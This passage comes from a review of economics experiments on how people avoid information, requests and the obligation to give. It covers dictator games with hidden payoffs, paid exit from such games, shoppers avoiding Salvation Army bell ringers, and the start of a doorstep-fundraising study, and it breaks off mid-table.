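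Moradi and Nesterov (2017), in *First Show Me the Money*, changed the order in which dictators learned the payoffs. In the standard game, a dictator sees at once which option pays her more. In the reversed version, run with students in Berlin, she had to decide whether to look at the recipient's payoffs before she knew which option paid her more. The share who looked rose from 66% to 85%, and selfish choices in the conflict state fell from 58% to 33%, close to the 29% among dictators who saw all the payoffs from the start.

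Moradi and Nesterov consider this evidence against the image explanation. A dictator who plans ahead knows she will see her own payoffs soon, so ignorance should be just as good an excuse in either order. They suggest instead that seeing one's own payoff first primes a person to think selfishly. In a further version, dictators saw the recipient's payoffs and could click to see their own. About a third did not click, and 85% of these chose the option better for the recipient. Some may have stayed ignorant to avoid the temptation to be selfish.

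Their main comparison has a weakness, however, because dictators in the reversed version had to click on a separate screen either to reveal the payoffs or to continue. The separate screen might have reduced ignorance by itself, as it did for Grossman, Hua and colleagues. The direction of the result is also in doubt, since the abstract of a 2018 version, *Moral Wiggle Room Reverted*, says dictators are more likely to avoid information when they do not yet know which action serves their own interest.

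Inattention alone probably can't explain why people avoid information. Momsen and Ohndorf (2023), in *Information avoidance*, asked people to choose between two options that each combined a payment to themselves with a contribution to a Red Cross fund for COVID-19 relief. According to Grossman and Hua, Momsen and Ohndorf conclude that willful ignorance cannot be inattention alone, and find that political attitudes are correlated with the kind of information people avoid. Hua (2025), in *I Didn't Know Either*, explains that some participants avoided learning about the donation when this served their own interest, while others avoided learning about their own payment to keep a moral commitment. People who were merely distracted would have no reason to differ in what they avoided in this way.

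### Norms that bind only those who know

Kai Spiekermann and Arne Weiss proposed another explanation in 2016, based on social norms rather than self-image. They suggested that many people feel bound by a norm only as far as they know it applies to them. They distinguished this subjective compliance from objective compliance, which requires people to find out the actual facts and do what the norm requires in light of them.

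Suppose that in the original game the norm requires the fair option in the conflict state, and that breaching it feels as bad to a dictator as losing n dollars, where n is more than 1. If she looks, she will choose the fair option in the conflict state, so she will earn $5 or $6 with equal probability, or $5.50 on average. If she doesn't look, she takes $6. An objective complier counts the 50% chance that she is breaching the norm, so ignorance is worth 6 − n/2 to her, which is less than 5.50, and she looks. A subjective complier doesn't count that chance while she remains ignorant, so ignorance is worth the full $6 to her, and she would pay up to 50 cents not to find out.

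Subjective compliers would therefore behave as Grossman and van der Weele's participants did. Some would pay to remain ignorant, and they would not mind finding out once their choice was final. So neither test distinguishes people who are protecting their self-image from people who sincerely believe they have no duty until they know about it.

The Frankfurt result suggests that committed subjective compliers are not very common. Participants who felt bound only by what they knew, and who would have minded a known breach more than losing €1, should have paid the €0.50 to stay ignorant, but only 12% did. Others may have felt that paying for ignorance was itself a breach, but in that case the norm binds them to more than what they know.

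If norms matter, people's beliefs about what others do should affect whether they stay ignorant. Hua tested this with 1,020 American participants. Each first guessed how many dictators in a similar experiment had looked at the recipient's payoffs. Hua then showed some participants one of three earlier results, in which 10%, 30% or 70% of dictators had stayed ignorant, and showed the others none. Participants who saw the 70% figure were 12 percentage points more likely to stay ignorant than those who saw the 10% figure.

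The details fit excuse-seeking less well. If people use others' ignorance to justify their own, those who had expected most dictators to look should have become more willing to stay ignorant when they learned otherwise, but they hardly changed. The minority who had expected widespread ignorance responded most. They became about 20 percentage points more likely to look when they learned that only 10% had stayed ignorant. Participants who knew from the start that they would be dictators also gave the same guesses as those who did not, so there was no sign that they had exaggerated others' ignorance in advance to excuse their own.

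Among participants who received no information about others, only 32% stayed ignorant, compared with 62% in an earlier experiment with a nearly identical screen. Hua suggests that guessing what others did was enough to make people look. But the two figures come from separate studies, and Hua's participants had also practiced on a mock screen, although another experiment with a practice round still found 60% ignorance. If guessing does have this effect, either explanation could account for it, since guessing both reminds people of a norm and makes them pay attention.

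### Observers, punishers and informers

An excuse is more useful if other people accept it. In the Frankfurt experiment, recipients rated how "social" a dictator was on a five-point scale. A dictator who took the selfish option was rated more favorably if she had chosen to stay ignorant than if she knew that it hurt the recipient. Grossman and van der Weele cite similar ratings collected by Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber. These results agree with the model, in which observers conclude that someone who knowingly refuses to help is purely selfish but give the ignorant person some benefit of the doubt.

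People who judge others less harshly can also punish them less. In an ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide money and a responder can reject the division, leaving both with nothing. Julian Conrads and Bernd Irlenbusch found that responders rejected unequal proposals less often if the proposer had chosen not to know what the responder would get. In 2014, Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber examined whether willful ignorance deflects punishment. Grossman and Hua report that willful ignorance can protect people from blame, depending on how observers assign responsibility.

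People who can punish unfairness sometimes avoid information too. Stüber (2025), in *The benefit of the doubt*, let third parties punish a dictator but did not require them to learn what the dictator had done. A substantial fraction chose not to find out and did not punish. If a witness to unfairness has some duty to respond, these third parties avoided it by staying ignorant, as dictators can also do.

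These findings cannot explain ignorance in the standard game, because recipients there never learn whether the dictator looked. They may explain why the excuse feels convincing in private, since a person who would forgive somebody else for not knowing can apply the same standard to herself.

Third parties can also remove the excuse. Grossman, Hua and colleagues added an informer who could show the dictator the recipient's payoffs whether or not she wanted to see them. Almost half of the dictators avoided the information but received it from the informer anyway. Most of these changed their choice to benefit the recipient, even at a cost to themselves. This is good evidence that ignorance had made them less generous, but not that they had wanted this effect, because an inattentive person would also change her mind on learning that her choice hurt someone.

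Knowing that there was an informer did not make dictators more likely to look for themselves. This is mildly surprising if they were relying on ignorance as an excuse, since they had reason to think it would not last. But a dictator who wanted an excuse might still hope that the informer would stay silent, and would lose little by waiting.

Outside the laboratory, people can often choose whom they listen to. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment by Ivan Soraperra and colleagues in which decision-makers picked their own advisers. Those who disliked information sought out advisers who suppressed it, so having potential informers made little difference to ignorance or generosity. Grossman and Hua also describe a 2025 experiment in which some third parties went along with a person's wish not to know, but most followed their own preferences when deciding whether to inform the person.

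### When uncertainty makes people more moral

The title of Yuyu Chen and Songfa Zhong's 2025 paper in *Econometrica*, "People Are More Moral in Uncertain Environments", seems to contradict the idea of moral wiggle room, which is that people use uncertainty as an excuse to behave worse.

The conflict is smaller than it appears because people can be uncertain about different things. In the hidden-payoff game, the dictator does not know which option helps the recipient until she looks, so uncertainty cannot encourage her to choose the generous one. But someone who is uncertain about, say, her own future income still knows what the generous act would be. She might give more because of that uncertainty and also avoid learning a fact that would oblige her to give.

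Results would contradict the idea that ignorance serves as an excuse only if people behaved better when they were uncertain how their choice affected someone else and could easily find out. Grossman and Hua instead cite Chen and Zhong among the evidence that people often seek information when it does not increase their moral obligations. We would expect this if people avoid information partly because of those obligations.

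### How much ignorance is excuse-seeking

Exley and Kessler's control condition gives the best available estimate of how much avoidance is strategic. Across their six studies, about 68% of dictators avoided the information when they could gain from doing so, and about 52% when they could not. The difference of roughly 16 points is a little under a quarter of all the avoidance. Grossman and van der Weele's first test suggests a higher share. In the standard version, 54% of dictators avoided the information, compared with 26% of those who could look only after choosing. If that 26% represents people with no strategic reason for ignorance, the other 28 points, or about half of the avoidance in the standard version, would be strategic. But that experiment was much smaller, and the dictators who chose first had also been made to think about the recipient's payoffs.

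The estimate of a quarter counts only people who would have looked if ignorance had offered no excuse. Some people who would have stayed ignorant anyway may also have welcomed the excuse, and no comparison between groups can identify them. On the other hand, a few people in that quarter may be subjective compliers, who sincerely think they owe nothing until they know.

The share of excuse-seekers among people who skip the information also depends on the experiment's layout, since a screen that makes skipping easy adds careless people to that group. The number of excuse-seekers per hundred participants may therefore be more informative. It is about 16 in Exley and Kessler's studies, where ignorance was free, and 12 in Frankfurt, where it cost half a euro.

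## Paying to leave a dictator game unnoticed

A dictator who leaves the recipient's payoff hidden is still playing the game, and the recipient still knows that somebody had money to share. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes let dictators pay $1 to leave the game without the recipient ever learning that there had been one.

Dana and colleagues ran their first study with 80 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who had come to fill in unrelated surveys for $10. After the surveys, half of them, the dictators, received written instructions to divide another $10 with an anonymous person in the room. The experimenter would then pass the instructions to the recipient, who would learn what choice the dictator had faced. After writing down a division, but before the recipient had heard anything, each dictator got a second sheet offering her $9 instead. If she accepted, the recipient got nothing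 and had no reason to think anything but the surveys had taken place. Taking the $9 did not let her leave the room any sooner.

Eleven of the 40 dictators took the $9. In a second study, nine of 21 did so in the same game. Across the two studies, 20 of 61 dictators, or about a third, took the $9.

Another 24 dictators in the second study played a "private" version, in which the recipient would never learn about the game whatever the dictator did. Any gift came with a note that thanked the recipient for their time and called the money an additional payment. Recipients were already collecting pay for other tasks and accepted the money without question. Only one of these dictators took the $9.

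| Game | Dictators | Average gift first chosen | Left for $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, recipient would know | 40 | $2.40 | 11 (28%) |
| Study 2, recipient would know | 21 | $2.67 | 9 (43%) |
| Study 2, private | 24 | $1.79 | 1 (4%) |

### Why preferences about money cannot explain leaving

A dictator who is simply selfish or simply generous has no reason to pay to leave, since staying offers each of them something better. Someone who hated being ahead (β above 1 in the Fehr–Schmidt formula) might prefer having $9 to having $10 when the recipient has nothing. Such a person would throw a dollar away to narrow the gap, but giving the dollar to the recipient narrows it by twice as much, so she should also stay. A spiteful dictator, who wants the recipient to have nothing, can stay and keep the full $10. Theories in which people give for the pleasure of giving do not explain leaving either,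 because a dictator who leaves gives nothing.

### What the recipient expects

Dana and colleagues illustrate their own explanation, that many dictators give what they think the recipient expects, with a formula adapted from a model of a passenger who wants to tip a cab driver exactly what the driver expects:

utility = 10 − g − a × |e − g|.

Here g is the gift, e is the amount the dictator thinks the recipient expects, and a measures how much she minds missing that amount. If e is $5, giving $5 is worth 5 to her and giving nothing is worth 10 − 5a, so she prefers giving $5 to giving nothing if a is above 1. Leaving reduces e to zero and is worth 9, which is better than either whenever a is above 0.2.

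The formula therefore explains why two kinds of dictator left. Of the 43 who had decided to give something, 17 changed their minds and took the $9. Three of the 18 who had decided to keep everything also took the $9. Those three were apparently willing to pay $1 to avoid disappointing the recipient, but not to give several dollars.

The private game tests this explanation because the recipient there expects nothing whether or not the dictator leaves, so paying $1 to leave brings the dictator no relief. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as nine of 21 against one of 24 only about three times in a thousand. Dana and colleagues argue that the result also counts against three other explanations: that dictators leave to escape responsibility for the recipient, to avoid making the choice, or because an experimenter who offers an option seems to want people to take it. All three should have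 led people to leave the private game too.

But expectations cannot be the only motive. If they were, everyone who had planned to give more than $1 would have left the standard game, and nobody would have given in the private one. Instead, 26 of the 43 givers stayed, and 13 of the 24 private dictators gave something. Dana and colleagues accept that some of the concern for recipients is genuine.

Dictators in the two standard games first chose to give about $152 in total, and those who left took back about $58 of it, or 38%. The remaining gifts averaged $1.54 per dictator, close to the $1.79 in the private game. As a rough estimate, then, somewhat more than a third of the giving depended on the recipient knowing about the game. The samples are small, though, and the difference in average gifts between the private game and the standard game in the same study was not statistically significant.

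Dana and colleagues suggest that caring about appearances is so useful in ordinary life that people cannot switch it off when it serves no purpose, so they pay even for the good opinion of someone who will never know who they are. As an example, they cite the social theorist Jon Elster's observation that most people would not pick their noses in full view of a passing train.

If dictators left mainly to protect their self-image, more of them should have left the private game. But the 95% confidence interval around one in 24 extends to about 21%, so the true share could be similar to the 12% in Frankfurt who paid not to see the recipient's payoff. *Sidestepping the rock and the hard place* (Lin, Schaumberg and Reich) reports that people avoid requests for help even in private and when doing so leaves them worse off. *Reluctant altruism* (Vu and Molho) describes a study in which people recycled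 fewer cans and bottles when the machine that refunded their deposits also let them donate the money to charity. Since a machine has no expectations, at least some avoidance must come from something other than fear of disappointing whoever is asking.

### The price of leaving

Because Dana and colleagues offered only $9, they could not tell a dictator who would have left for $5 from one who would have refused $8.50. In *Is generosity involuntary?*, Broberg, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2007) had 119 students in Stockholm each act as dictator, dividing 100 Swedish kronor (about $14) and then stating the smallest sum for which they would leave the game. The experimenter then drew a price at random. If it was at least as high as the sum a student had stated, she received the drawn price and left. Otherwise, she played. Her answer affected whether she left but not what she would get for leaving,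 so she had no reason to misstate it.

The students named an average price of 82% of the endowment. Only 36% named the full 100 kronor or more, the prices that fit either selfishness or a preference about how the money is distributed.

Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2006) later reanalyzed these data in *Sorting, Prices, and Social Preferences*. Their figures imply that 75 students (63%) would have left for 90 kronor, the equivalent of Dana and colleagues' $9, and that 40 (34%) would have left for 50. Most of those 40 named a price at or just below 50, yet on average they had given away only about 30 kronor. They would have kept about 70 by playing, so the expectations formula implies that they should have demanded about that much to leave. Perhaps giving did not remove all their discomfort, or perhaps they chose 50 because it was a round number.

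Some of the high prices are also hard to believe. Six students would apparently have turned down 150 kronor for themselves to play for 100 and give about half of it away. The prices are good evidence that many people would give up some money to leave, but weaker evidence of how much.

### Who leaves and who comes back

Lazear and colleagues studied who stays in a dictator game when people can leave. They distinguish willing sharers, who give and are glad of the chance; reluctant sharers, who give if they are in the game but would rather not be in it; and non-sharers, who never give.

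In their first experiment, in Berkeley and Barcelona, the recipients went to another room to fill in a questionnaire. Each dictator then opened one of two envelopes, one for playing the game and one for staying out. She had $10 either way, so leaving was free, and if she stayed out, her would-be recipient was told nothing. At Berkeley, 64% of dictators shared when they had to play and 38% when they could leave.

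Some dictators avoided sharing even after the recipient had given them money. In another experiment at Berkeley, the recipient first chose whether to share $2 with the future dictator, without knowing that a larger game would follow. Among dictators who had received $1, 88% shared when they had to play and 65% when they could leave. Among those who had received nothing, a fifth could have had the same $10 by leaving but chose to play and give nothing, presumably because they wanted the recipient to find out.

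Lazear and colleagues had 94 dictators in Pittsburgh make a series of decisions, one of which would count, in order to classify them. The dictators first had to play for $10 and could then choose whether to play again. About 41% were reluctant sharers, 29% willing sharers and 23% non-sharers. When they had to play, the willing sharers gave $4.46 on average and the reluctant ones $3.10.

In the later decisions, the endowment in the game rose while the payment for staying out remained $10. This subsidy should attract the least generous people first. Willing sharers are already playing, and non-sharers will come in for any extra money. In the simplest case, a reluctant sharer returns once the amount she would keep exceeds $10. If she gives away a fraction s of an endowment w, she returns when

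(1 − s)w > 10, that is, when w > 10/(1 − s).

Someone who gives 10% of the endowment returns to the game when it passes about $11.11. The threshold is $12.50 for someone who gives 20% and $20 for someone who gives half.

The results followed this pattern. Reluctant sharers who had given $1.25 or less had all returned to the game by the fourth decision, while those who had given more returned only for larger subsidies. In the version where dictators handed over the result in person, 38% played for $10, 58% for $11, 73% for $13 and all of them for $20. Across both versions, the average gift among those who played fell from $2.88 with no subsidy to $2.22 with a subsidy of $1.

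Total giving still rose, but inefficiently. When dictators remained anonymous, raising the endowment to $12 brought 76% of them into the game. This cost about $1.52 per dictator and increased the average recipient's income by 30 cents. Lazear and colleagues compare this to tourism in poor countries, where low prices attract both visitors who want to help and visitors who only like the prices, while people who would feel obliged to help if asked go elsewhere.

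People who give up money to play tend to give more. When staying out paid $11 and the game was still worth $10, only 12 of 54 dictators played, but they gave an average of $3.50, compared with $2.21 when everyone had to play. Twelve people is a small group, but the pattern was the same in Stockholm. The 14 students who would have turned down 110 kronor to play gave about 38 kronor, compared with 27 for the whole sample.

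### Giving and giving in

Cain, Dana and Newman (2014), in *Giving Versus Giving In*, use "giving" for willing help and "giving in" for reluctant help, often given because of social pressure or a feeling of obligation. An ordinary dictator game cannot distinguish them, since a willing $5 and a reluctant $5 look the same. The difference shows when people can leave, because someone who gives in would rather avoid the situation.

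Dana and colleagues had suggested that the people who seem most generous may also be the most eager to avoid being asked. The Pittsburgh results support this only among reluctant sharers, the most generous of whom were the hardest to bring back into the game. As a group, reluctant sharers gave less than willing ones, so generosity was on the whole a sign of willingness.

Reluctant sharers may still care about the recipient. Lazear and colleagues include among them people who give because they cannot bear to hurt someone's feelings. They also mention people who would like to share something but feel pressed to share too much. A dictator who would happily give $2, but thinks the recipient expects $5, may leave to avoid that expectation and give nothing.

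Leaving shows that a person would rather not face the choice, but not whether she is protecting her image, dreading her own sympathy or escaping a demand she thinks excessive. Vu and Molho therefore go further than the exit experiments support when they define "giving in" as help driven by the wish to see oneself, or be seen, in a good light.

### Whether the experiment itself encouraged people to leave

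Few people outside a laboratory are offered $9 to keep a stranger from hearing about $10, so participants might take the offer because they are confused or because the experimenter seems to want them to. The private game rules out the simplest version of this objection, that some people will take any option they are offered. It doesn't rule out that participants took the offer because they guessed what the experimenter hoped to see. The offer has an obvious purpose only when the recipient would otherwise find out, so a student could have made that guess in the standard game but not in the private one.

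Lazear and colleagues' design makes this less likely. Their dictators knew about both options from the start and had to open an envelope whichever they chose, so the option to leave did not come as a surprise after they had made up their minds. The order in which people returned to the game is even better evidence. A student trying to please the experimenter might have guessed that the rising endowment was meant to tempt her into the game, but she is unlikely to have guessed that she should return sooner if she had given less.

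Some participants were confused. In the version with a cost of entry, one man played because he thought he would otherwise lose his participation fee. Lazear and colleagues then began asking participants for their reasons and excluded four who had clearly misunderstood. That much confusion could affect a result based on 12 people, but it could not explain why more than half of the dictators at Berkeley left when leaving was free.

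Chao and Chapman (2020), in *Saving Face Through Preference Signaling and Obligation Avoidance*, replaced the unusual offer with a more familiar one, the chance to refuse a small gift. Pairs of players took turns as dictator, first with $0.50 and then with $2. When the first recipient could return the $0.50, 20% did so. Having this option made players more selfish in the $2 game, and they earned more overall. Unlike quiet exit, returning the money does not keep the other player uninformed, so these players cannot have been relying on their partner's ignorance. Chao and Chapman suggest that they gave up 50 cents to avoid feeling obliged to be fair with $2.

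## Shoppers who use the other door to avoid a charity collector

Students who pay to leave a dictator game know they are in an experiment. Andreoni and colleagues looked for similar behavior among supermarket shoppers who did not know anyone was studying them. They worked with the Salvation Army, a Christian charity. Before Christmas, its volunteers stand outside American stores in red aprons and Santa hats, ringing a bell beside a red kettle that collects cash donations. The campaign raises more than $100 million a year, so nearly every shopper would have known what the bell meant.

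The store had two main doors, both facing the parking lot. A bell ringer always stood at door 1, and half the time a second ringer stood at door 2. The researchers also varied whether the ringers spoke. Silent ringers avoided eye contact and spoke only to thank people who gave. Asking ringers looked at each passerby and said, "Hi, how are you? Merry Christmas. Please give today." This greeting contained no information about the charity, so any increase in donations could not come from shoppers learning what the money was for.

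The experiment ran from Monday to Thursday, December 7–10, 2009, in 16 blocks of 92 minutes. Each of the four conditions came up once a day and once in each time slot, so that a busy day or hour would not favor any of them. Two assistants in parked cars counted the adults who went through doors 1 and 2. Each entry or exit was one "passing", so a shopper who both entered and left through these doors counted twice. The counts add up to 17,662, though the paper's text gives 17,622.

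### Measuring avoidance from door traffic

| Ringers | Door 1 passings | Door 2 passings | Givers per 23 minutes | Donations per 92 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, silent | 2,563 | 2,284 | 7.4 | $30 |
| Two, silent | 2,508 | 2,174 | 12.4 | $63 |
| One, asking | 1,728 | 2,321 | 11.5 | $51 |
| Two, asking | 1,918 | 2,166 | 19.0 | $91 |

Nobody can count the people who would have used a door but didn't, so Andreoni and colleagues compared traffic across conditions. When the only ringer was silent, door 1 had 2,563 passings. When she asked aloud, it had 1,728. The share who avoided her request is therefore

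(2,563 − 1,728) / 2,563 = 835 / 2,563 = 32.6%.

Door 2, where nobody was collecting, gained only 37 of the 835 passings that door 1 lost. The other 798 were not counted at either door. Most of these shoppers had apparently used a third door, around the corner from door 1, which led into the store through a small recycling area. When ringers at both main doors asked for donations, traffic through door 1 was 25.2% lower than with one silent ringer.

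The 32.6% is a share of the traffic that would have used door 1. As a share of the traffic through both main doors, it is about 17%.

Shoppers did little to avoid silent ringers. Adding a second silent ringer reduced total traffic through the main doors by 3.4%, which could easily be due to chance. A single silent ringer at door 1 did not lead shoppers to use door 2 instead.

Because the count combines entries with exits, some of the avoidance may have had an innocent reason. A shopper who had put a dollar in the kettle on her way in might have left by another door to avoid being asked again. Avoiding the ringer also took less foresight on the way out, because shoppers who had come in past the ringer already knew whether she was speaking to people, which may be hard to tell from a parked car.

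### The third door and other flaws

Andreoni and colleagues admit three flaws in their design. When they chose the store, they did not realize that shoppers could enter through the recycling area, so they never counted traffic there. They had only 16 blocks, so the asking conditions might by chance have fallen in hours that were quiet anyway. They also had no periods without ringers as a baseline.

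The researchers returned in the summer of 2013 and counted traffic through all three doors for four days, at the same hours and on the same weekdays, with nobody collecting. Traffic through the main doors ranged only from 4,316 to 4,443 passings across the slots used for the four conditions, so the asking conditions had not fallen in regularly quiet slots. The recycling door consistently took about 17% of all traffic. If its usual share was the same in 2009, the missing 798 passings would have raised its traffic by roughly 80%, a large but believable increase for a door just around the corner.

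A simpler check uses only the original data. Each block had four 23-minute sessions, and the quietest of the 32 silent sessions had 235 passings. Nearly half of the asking sessions (15 of 32) had fewer than that. The researchers put the odds of this happening by chance at less than one in 10,000. One-off events in December 2009 could still have reduced traffic in particular blocks, but they would have had to coincide repeatedly with the asking conditions over four days.

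The later counts do not fully make up for the missing baseline. The researchers estimated that the store was about 10% busier in December 2009 than in the summer of 2013, but they did so by assuming that silent ringers had driven almost nobody away. They therefore cannot say how many people used the recycling door to avoid a silent ringer. If some did, the true rate of avoiding ringers who asked was higher than 32.6%.

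### Who gave and who stayed away

Asking aloud drove people away but still brought in more money. Donations rose by 69% with one ringer and by 45% with two, and the number of givers rose by a little over half in both cases. Asking was about as effective as adding a second silent ringer.

A second ringer raised the number of givers by 67% when the ringers were silent and by 65% when they asked. The total donated rose by 110% and 80%, respectively. The two main doors had about equal traffic, so if nobody changed doors because of the ringers, a second one should have doubled the number of givers. If most givers had gone out of their way to find a ringer, the second one would have added little. If most had preferred to avoid the request, a lone ringer would have collected very little. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most donations came from passive givers, who neither sought nor avoided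 the ringers but gave because one happened to be at their door.

The researchers also infer that most of the people who avoided the ringer would have refused her. Their evidence is that slightly more people gave at door 1 when the asking ringer there was alone, and so easier to avoid, than when a colleague stood at door 2. This evidence is weak because traffic through door 1 differed by only 190 passings between the two conditions. Another 645 passings were missing from door 1 in both, and the comparison gives no evidence about what those people would have done. The conclusion is probably still right, because most people refuse. A lone asking ringer received about 184 donations from 1,728 passings, so roughly nine passings in ten brought in nothing. The avoiders would have had to be far more generous than everyone else for most of them to give.

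### Empathy and self-control

If people avoid requests to control their own empathy and guilt, as Andreoni and colleagues suggest, a shopper has to decide in the parking lot, while she is still calm, whether to expose herself to the ringer. She takes another door if

value of avoiding − cost of the detour > value of passing the ringer.

Shoppers may avoid the ringer because they expect to give more than they now think sensible, or because they expect to refuse and feel bad about it.

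This would explain why shoppers avoided only the ringers who spoke. A shopper can pass a silent ringer by looking straight ahead, much as children in Walter Mischel's experiments resisted a marshmallow by turning their backs on it. But it is rude to ignore a ringer who makes eye contact and says hello, so the shopper must give, refuse and feel guilty, or use another door.

An earlier laboratory experiment by Andreoni and Rao had given the researchers reason to expect this. Recipients in a dictator game who could ask for a share tended to get what they asked for. When only the dictators could send a message, they nearly always kept everything and apologized. But they became much more generous if they first had to write the request they would make as a recipient. Andreoni and Rao interpret this to mean that people do not normally think about what the other person would ask for, and give more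 when they have to.

Psychologists had already found that people sometimes avoid empathy to escape its consequences. Shaw, Batson and Todd (1994), in *Empathy Avoidance*, let participants choose between two versions of a homeless man's appeal for help, only one of which was designed to arouse empathy. Some knew they would soon have a chance to help him and that helping would demand a lot of them. They chose the empathy-arousing version less often than participants who did not know about the opportunity or who thought helping would demand little.

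Participants who chose the drier version arranged to be less moved by the request, which made refusing easier, but they still had the opportunity to help. The experiment therefore isolates empathy better than the supermarket study does, but it is not quite a case of duty avoidance.

Mark Pancer and four colleagues reported in 1979 that passersby stayed farther from a charity's display when it came with a request for donations than when it only gave information. In a later study, Pancer left a donation table unattended in a busy university walkway and found that people stayed farther away when it showed a suffering child than when it showed a healthy one. Because the table was unattended, pressure from a collector cannot explain the difference. But people may also dislike looking at a suffering child, even when nobody wants their money. Kant's warning against shunning the places where the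 poor are found applies whether people are avoiding a request or a painful sight.

People may also avoid empathy because it takes mental effort. *Empathy is hard work* (Cameron et al., 2019) reports 11 studies with 1,204 participants. Given a choice, people tended to avoid empathizing with others, and those who avoided it found it more effortful. The avoidance disappeared when the researchers made people feel that they were good at empathizing. A shopper might therefore use the other door to save effort, without considering what empathy might lead her to do.

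The supermarket results fit only part of the self-control account. That account compares avoiders to a dieter who keeps away from chocolate cake, which suits shoppers who fear giving too much. But if most avoiders would have refused to give, they were escaping the discomfort of saying no, which need not come from empathy. Andreoni and colleagues concede that a model based on social pressure could also explain their results, and that they did not test the role of empathy directly.

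### Whether image concerns can explain the result

Andreoni and colleagues reject the explanation that shoppers give to seem generous, to the ringer or to themselves, and use another door to have an excuse for not giving. A shopper can look just as good by giving to a silent ringer as to one who asks, so if image were the motive, people should have avoided silent ringers too. The explanation might still hold if people could pretend they hadn't noticed a silent ringer, but she stood a few feet from the entrance in a bright red apron, ringing a bell.

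That argument shows that shoppers noticed the ringer, but whether they were worried about their image depends on whether they thought she had noticed them. A ringer who avoids eye contact may not notice who walks by, while one who has just wished a shopper a merry Christmas knows when he walks past without giving. A shopper who cares what she thinks of him therefore has more reason to avoid her when she speaks, even though the kettle is equally visible either way.

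The shopper can also keep a good opinion of himself more easily when the ringer doesn't speak, because he can put off giving, like Mossé's commuter. A direct request makes that harder, so refusing one reflects worse on his character than ignoring a bell.

Andreoni and colleagues add that avoidance could protect a shopper's self-image only if he were unaware of going out of his way. But in Grossman and van der Weele's model, people knowingly choose ignorance because it reflects less badly on them than an outright refusal would. Shoppers could choose the far door for the same reason. The Boston results therefore count against the idea that people avoid any opportunity to look generous, but are compatible with the idea that they avoid having to refuse somebody.

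Spurlino (2022), in *Out of Sight or Out of Mind?*, tried to separate the two accounts by imagining a shopper in an invisibility cloak, who could still hear the request and be moved by it but whose response nobody would see. In Spurlino's online version, 62 students at New York University each decided how much of $10 to give to a COVID-19 relief fund, and 62 others wrote messages in support of the funds. In one round, donors chose whether the writer would learn what they gave. In another, they chose whether to read the writer's message. Their choice took effect only 60% of the time, so Spurlino could also see how donors behaved when it was not carried out.

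Of the donors, 48% chose to keep their gift hidden, but only 21% chose not to read the message. Reading it raised the average gift by about $1, nearly as much as the $1.30 from being seen, though neither increase was quite statistically significant. People who knew the message would make them give more, and wanted to prevent this, should have avoided it. Those who tried to hide their gift gave about $3 whether or not they succeeded. Being seen apparently made them uncomfortable without making them more generous, as with shoppers who avoid a ringer they would have refused.

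*Avoidance of Altruistic Triggers* (Figueroa, Mol and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment with the opposite ranking. In it, 1,400 people online could avoid either something meant to arouse empathy or something meant to apply social pressure. Both increased donations, and people avoided both, but they avoided the empathy trigger more. The rankings may differ because Spurlino's donors could avoid only a short text by a fellow student, which they might have read out of curiosity, whereas Figueroa and colleagues used videos. With a sample this large, it is likely that some people do avoid empathy itself. This does not show that shoppers in Boston were doing so, since a three-sentence greeting is not very moving.

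### The Alaska replication

In *Fair weather avoidance* (2015), Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues repeated the experiment in November 2013 at a large store in Anchorage with only two doors. In some hours a male student stood at the right-hand door and asked shoppers to buy a $1 pin to support the Polycystic Kidney Disease Foundation, a charity few of them would have known. In other hours nobody was collecting, which gave the study a baseline that the Boston one lacked. The researchers counted 7,276 people entering the store, but not those leaving.

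On three days of normal weather, 51.2% of shoppers used the right-hand door when nobody was there and 46.2% did when the student was there. After adjusting for day and time, the researchers estimated a drop of 4.5 percentage points, or 8.9% of the people who would have used that door. An earlier version of the paper (2014) gave the rate of avoidance as 4.5%, but that is a share of everyone who entered the store, so 8.9% is the figure to compare with Boston's 32.6%.

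The fourth day was unusually cold, at 0°F (−18°C), and shoppers showed almost no avoidance: 50.9% used the right-hand door with the student there and 51.6% without him. Trachtman and colleagues suggest that the cold made the longer walk not worth it. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single hour of collecting, in which 680 people entered. A rough 95% confidence interval for avoidance in that hour runs from about −4 to +5.5 percentage points. This includes the rate on the normal days, so the hour may just have been unusual.

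Trachtman and colleagues give two likely reasons why avoidance was so much lower than in Boston. The Boston store had a convenient extra door close to the ringer, and the Boston count included people who avoided her on their way out. The Boston traffic figures support the first reason. Door 1 lost 835 passings, but only 37 of them, or 1.4% of door 1's usual traffic, moved to the other main door. Boston shoppers were therefore no more willing than Anchorage shoppers to walk to the other main entrance, and nearly all of the difference came from the recycling door.

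The rate of avoidance depends as much on how easily shoppers can avoid the collector as on how strongly they dislike being asked. Many shoppers will take a few extra steps around a corner to avoid a request, but far fewer will cross the front of the store. The two studies also differed in the charity, the pins and the sex of the collector, so the effects of these differences cannot be separated from that of the doors.

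Andreoni and colleagues use the length of the detour to estimate the cost of avoidance. Walking from door 1 to the recycling door added about 70 feet, or 16 seconds. At the local average wage of $18 an hour, that time is worth 8 cents, so a shopper who was just willing to make the detour would have paid about 8 cents to avoid having to refuse. They estimate that the campaign cost the average shopper 12 cents when ringers at both doors asked for donations. Donations made up 60% of this, the discomfort of refusing 25%, and avoidance 15%.

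On these figures, the campaign did more good than harm if a donated dollar was worth at least 62.5 cents to society, even if givers only barely preferred giving to refusing. The estimate assumes that refusing cost the people who did not avoid the ringers between 0 and 8 cents, or 4 cents on average. But shoppers who parked near door 2 would have had to walk past door 1 to reach the recycling door, so some of them may have minded refusing much more than the estimate assumes and still had no convenient way to avoid it.

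## Householders warned that a fundraiser will call

A shopper who hears a fundraiser's bell from the parking lot can choose another door, but most householders don't know a fundraiser is coming until the doorbell rings. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, gave some households a day's warning to see whether they would use it to meet or avoid the fundraiser.

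Between April and October 2008, student fundraisers called at 7,668 homes in wealthy towns around Chicago. They collected for either La Rabida, a well-liked local children's hospital, or an out-of-state hurricane research center that few residents knew. They visited 3,166 households without notice. Another 3,432 found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, which usually gave the hour of the visit. The remaining 1,070 got a flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed, and the fundraiser did not knock at homes that had ticked it.

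If people give because they enjoy it, more of them should answer the door after getting the flyer, and the box should make no difference. If they give because refusing is awkward, fewer should answer, and the box should reduce the number further.

| | Rate without notice | Change with flyer | Change with flyer and box |
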